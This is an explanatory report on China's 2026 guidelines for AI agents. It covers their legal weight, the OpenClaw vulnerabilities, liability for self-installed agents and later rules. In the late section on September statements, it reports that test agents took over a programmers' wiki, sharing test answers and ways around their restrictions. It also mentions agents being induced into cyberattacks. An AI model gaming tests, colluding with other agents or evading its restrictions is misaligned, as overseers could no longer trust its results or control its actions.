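The guidelines would have given the accountant's employer little to enforce after the theft, partly because of their legal status and the three bodies' reasons for writing them. Xinhua traced China's rule-making on agents to flaws in open-source software, whereas the CAC mainly cited a plan to spread AI through the economy.

### Did OpenClaw prompt the guidelines?

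The timing and content of the guidelines seem to support Xinhua's later report. OpenClaw was widely used in China by March, officials issued warnings from February to April, and the guidelines followed on 8 May. Their clauses on permissions, vulnerabilities and extension tools cover much of what went wrong with OpenClaw.

However, the 111 vulnerabilities that Xinhua cited can hardly have prompted the guidelines. CNNVD's count ended on 28 April, and three government bodies are unlikely to have written and agreed 38 clauses in the next ten days. The earlier warnings could have influenced the guidelines, but so could other events. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that they came just over two weeks after Chinese authorities blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus, and interprets that decision as a sign that Beijing considers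 agents strategically sensitive. The Manus case fits the dates as well as OpenClaw does, so timing alone is weak evidence that either prompted the guidelines.

Several of the concerns in the security clauses also predate OpenClaw, which Steinberger published in November 2025. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article of 14 September that The Straits Times carried, traces the fear of losing control to an AI safety framework of September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the next version of the framework, from September 2025, responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models.

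The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave its reasons for the guidelines on the day of publication. Asked about the background, an official first cited the rapid spread of phone assistants, device managers and cloud agents, and the risks created by their autonomy and broad permissions. The official then cited Xi Jinping's call for laws, standards and early-warning systems for AI, and the August 2025 AI Plus plan, which set an adoption target of over 70 per cent. The CAC called the guidelines "a concrete measure for carrying out" that plan. In that answer, the official did not mention OpenClaw, open-source software or a rise in vulnerabilities.

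The text of the guidelines suggests that OpenClaw was not the main reason for them. They do not name it. That might be a matter of style in a national policy document, but Chinese authorities had named OpenClaw in repeated warnings, and TC260 had put it in the title of a draft five weeks earlier. The guidelines also contain no specific clause on exposed gateways or unsafe default settings, which one would expect if OpenClaw had been the main reason, and they encourage more work on open-source agents.

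人民日报's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026) ("Why set rules for AI that can do work?"), a 12 May commentary by the economics desk of the Communist Party's main newspaper, also linked the guidelines to OpenClaw. To explain why the guidelines had come now, it began with the rapid progress of Chinese models and their growing role in everyday work. It then explained that an agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's, and gave OpenClaw as an example of an agent that people could induce to launch cyberattacks. This supports a weaker version of Xinhua's claim, in which OpenClaw is one reason among several. However, the commentary is a newspaper's explanation, not a record of what the drafters discussed.

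The best explanation is that AI Plus created the need for a policy on agents and OpenClaw made the security part more urgent. A similar document would probably have appeared in 2026 even without OpenClaw. OpenClaw may have brought the date forward or strengthened some clauses, but outsiders can't tell which ones without an earlier draft to compare. Xinhua's explanation fits the other measures of that spring better, since the March warnings and TC260's draft were plainly responses to OpenClaw.

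### What "implementation opinions" can and cannot do

Chinese legislation has several levels. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council issues administrative regulations. Ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which usually have "measures" or "provisions" in their titles. Policy documents, including opinions, plans and notices, rank below all of these. Implementation opinions set out how officials and organisations should carry out an existing policy, in this case AI Plus.

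China's Administrative Penalty Law allows laws, regulations and rules to create penalties, but not documents at the lowest level. A regulator therefore cannot fine a company just for ignoring clause 6 on user authorisation. It can act if the same conduct breaks a binding law, and several could apply to an agent:

- The Personal Information Protection Law covers a supplier whose agent leaks its customers' correspondence. In serious cases the fine can reach 50 million yuan (about $7.3 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.
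- The Cybersecurity Law requires suppliers of network products to act promptly on security flaws they discover and to tell users. This partly makes up for the missing deadline in the guidelines.
- The Data Security Law requires organisations to protect the data they handle, which would matter if an employee's agent copied a company's production records.
- The Criminal Law covers people who break into computers or steal data from them, such as the author of a counterfeit skill with a Trojan inside.

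The 2023 regulation on generative AI also applies to services offered to the public in China, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Latham & Watkins. A hosted product such as KimiClaw very probably falls under it. The regulation mainly concerns training data, content and complaints, so it would do little about an agent that deletes files.

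The guidelines can still affect how regulators apply these laws. If a supplier argues that a user consented to everything during installation, a regulator could cite clause 6 as the expected standard and ask why the agent didn't seek approval for a payment. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes a similar role for the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is not mandatory but which he says regulators may use as a benchmark.

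Opinions also carry more weight inside the state than outside it. According to a China Policy summary, Wang Xinrui of the law firm Shihui Partners thinks the guidelines are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms. The head of a state hospital has superiors who can demand compliance without a fine, while a retired electronics worker running OpenClaw on a laptop has no such superiors.

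### The disputed date of 15 July

The guidelines' clauses on technical foundations and security contain neither a start date nor fines. In June, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* listed only the guidelines' adoption on 8 May. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says in an AI-assisted note that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026, but that date is almost certainly a mistake.

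A different document, the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which five government bodies had published on 10 April, did take effect on 15 July. It is easy to confuse with the guidelines because the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued both. Nair, in *China activates world’s first national AI agent governance framework*, mixes them up by describing both as binding regulations that China activated on 15 July.

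The Interim Measures are binding. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) where no other law sets a penalty. The maximum doubles if the violation endangers people's lives or health and has harmful consequences. But the measures apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions, and Latham & Watkins notes that they expressly exclude work assistants. They don't cover someone who uses OpenClaw to sort invoices or book a dentist, so confusing the two documents would greatly exaggerate the legal controls on OpenClaw.

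Other reports can also make the guidelines sound stricter than they are. The September article in The Straits Times says that they "require developers" to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, but the relevant clause does not mention developers or anyone else.

### Who answers for a self-installed agent?

Filing and recall, the strongest measures in the guidelines, depend on a supplier that regulators can contact. A copy of OpenClaw downloaded from GitHub may not have one. The OpenClaw Foundation gives the code away under a licence that disclaims liability. The company that supplies the language model does not control the agent's settings, and the developers who wrote the agent's skills may be anonymous.

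That leaves the user, whom regulators would struggle to find. The Personal Information Protection Law, the law most likely to apply, also exempts people who handle data for personal or family purposes, such as someone whose agent reads friends' emails at home. Regulators would have more success with the companies and organisations around the user.

Chinese cloud providers are the most practical place to start. They are registered companies that already answer to regulators, and their one-click installers set the defaults for many customers. Regulators could ask them to install only a current version, create a strong access token and keep the gateway closed to the internet until the customer chooses to open it. Providers could also scan their own networks for open gateways and warn the owners.

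About half of the exposed machines that CyberDesserts found in March were on Chinese companies' clouds, so safe settings on those clouds could remove a large share of the visible problem. They would not protect laptops, and customers who control a rented server can undo them.

Skill registries could stop some malicious packages before anyone installs them. The rules on human-like services already require something comparable of app stores, which must check that an app has completed its safety assessment and filing before listing it, and must act against violations, for example by removing the app. A similar rule could require skill registries to verify uploaders' identities and remove reported malware within a day. Requiring a separate filing for every skill would be unrealistic, since ClawHub alone had more than 10,000 in February. Chinese regulators could do little about a foreign registry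 except block it, and users could still get skills from GitHub or a chat group.

Employers can do more than registries about office computers because they control the machines, but they first have to know the agent is there. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, Walt Powell explains that OpenClaw often runs outside normal software development and may not appear in a company's lists of code and applications. An IT department that checks only those lists could miss a copy on an accountant's laptop, so it would have to inspect the laptops or network traffic. An employer can also stop staff from installing programs without permission, which works even if nobody has heard of the agent.

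Standards could help by giving other services a reason to reject unidentified agents. On 26 June, the State Administration for Market Regulation released national documents on connections between agents, including an identity system. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, cites state television's description of a unified framework for all AI agents. The owner of a self-installed copy has no reason to get an identity code as long as the copy can do everything without one. If banks and large platforms accepted only registered agents, the owner would have to register it or lose access to those services.

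That would give regulators a responsible person to contact, but ordinary users would have to identify themselves to run free software, and smaller open-source projects might find the process too difficult.

### What followed up to December 2026

Official bodies and companies have produced a good deal since May, most of it voluntary.

| Date (2026) | Development | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May | Guide to agents in the courts | Guidance from a research group |
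| 26 June | National documents on connections between agents | Technical guidance |
| 1 July | TC260's guide to deploying and using agents | Practice guidance |
| 15 July | Rules on human-like AI services take effect | Binding, with fines |
| 29 July | TC260's proposals on AI browsers and agent interaction | Draft guidance |
| 14 September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Not mandatory |
| 4 November | Industry convention on agents | Voluntary pledge |

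The June documents follow most directly from the guidelines, which call for wider use of the agent interconnection protocol. They are guidance documents, so a company can ignore them without breaking a rule, despite the term "national standard". State television emphasised their commercial benefits, saying companies could connect standard components, spend less on development and launch products sooner.

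In May, a group from the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, a Shenzhen data institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published a guide for one sensitive sector, the courts, titled *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guide to the application of agent technology in the judicial field"). It supports using agents for repetitive jobs such as serving documents and entering information. The main risk it identifies is that judges could end up handing their core powers to software. This resembles the distinction in clause 6 between decisions for people and decisions for agents, but the guide may have been finished before the guidelines appeared. It is also not a rule issued by the sector's regulator, as clause 11 would require.

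In November, 20 organisations launched a self-regulatory convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's research institute, led the group, which included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. They promised better security defences, trust mechanisms, user protection and wider industrial use. They also agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee their work on agents. The announcement gives no penalty for breaking the pledge, and the founders include companies that sell agents.

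Outside testing has advanced less visibly. According to the Reuters article, Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments and envisage outside bodies testing open models. That falls short of the testing market described in clause 12.

No regulator is publicly known to have punished anyone for breaching the guidelines, as expected given their legal status. The binding rules on human-like services had a faster effect. *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that some major platforms suspended role-play features because of the compliance requirements. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan is small for such companies, so the power to order a service to stop probably mattered more.

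By September, official statements about agents were no longer mainly about open-source software. On 17 September, the Ministry of State Security warned about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki during tests in May and June. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), the agents posted more than 10,000 messages there, sharing answers to test tasks and ways around their restrictions. The ministry advised people to stop any agent that acts without authorisation and to preserve its records. It also criticised the companies involved for not disclosing the problem promptly. The agents came from a commercial developer, so the incident shows that closed software does not prevent loss of control.

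界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC cybersecurity official, presented five kinds of AI risk on 1 September. A Global Times headline, apparently about the same briefing, mentions "OpenClaw-like agent hijack". The CAC was therefore probably willing to use OpenClaw as an example of a wider risk, even though it had not named OpenClaw in its explanation in May.

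More binding rules may follow. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also called for faster work on AI law. Neither statement commits China to a particular rule for agents or to a date.

### Practical or vague?

Wang Xinrui finds the guidelines practical because the parts on technical foundations and standards contain concrete tasks, such as data interfaces, trusted connections and quality evaluation. Wang also argues that central coordination can prevent companies from duplicating work. Short laws on specific problems could follow as products mature. The June documents support this view, since they provided detailed specifications for one of those tasks within seven weeks, although the work had begun well before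 May.

Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Its author thinks the government is more concerned with integrating AI into the economy than with distant catastrophes. Ofonagoro (2026) makes a similar point in *China’s Answer to AI Safety*, contrasting China's controls on agents with the American debate about slowing AI development. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao sees a shift from broad principles to more detailed and operational rules on AI ethics, agents and human-like services. She links this shift to the spread of open-source agents since late 2025 and to research on stolen credentials and prompt injection.

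Other commentators put more emphasis on how much remains to be done. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the guidelines "high-level opinions", which implies that the regulation itself is still to come. A University of Hong Kong web page describes them as typically top-down, with priorities for 19 fields of use, and contrasts them with the bottom-up framework for agents that Singapore published in January.

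The favourable and more reserved views largely concern different parts of the guidelines. Wang's examples of concrete content come from the foundations, where engineers can agree on an interface and test whether two agents connect. The security clauses offer no comparable test. Flexibility makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, and a rule based on OpenClaw's March version would already be out of date. But some requirements would have stayed useful through every version since, such as closing the gateway to strangers by default and telling users about serious flaws within a fixed number of days.
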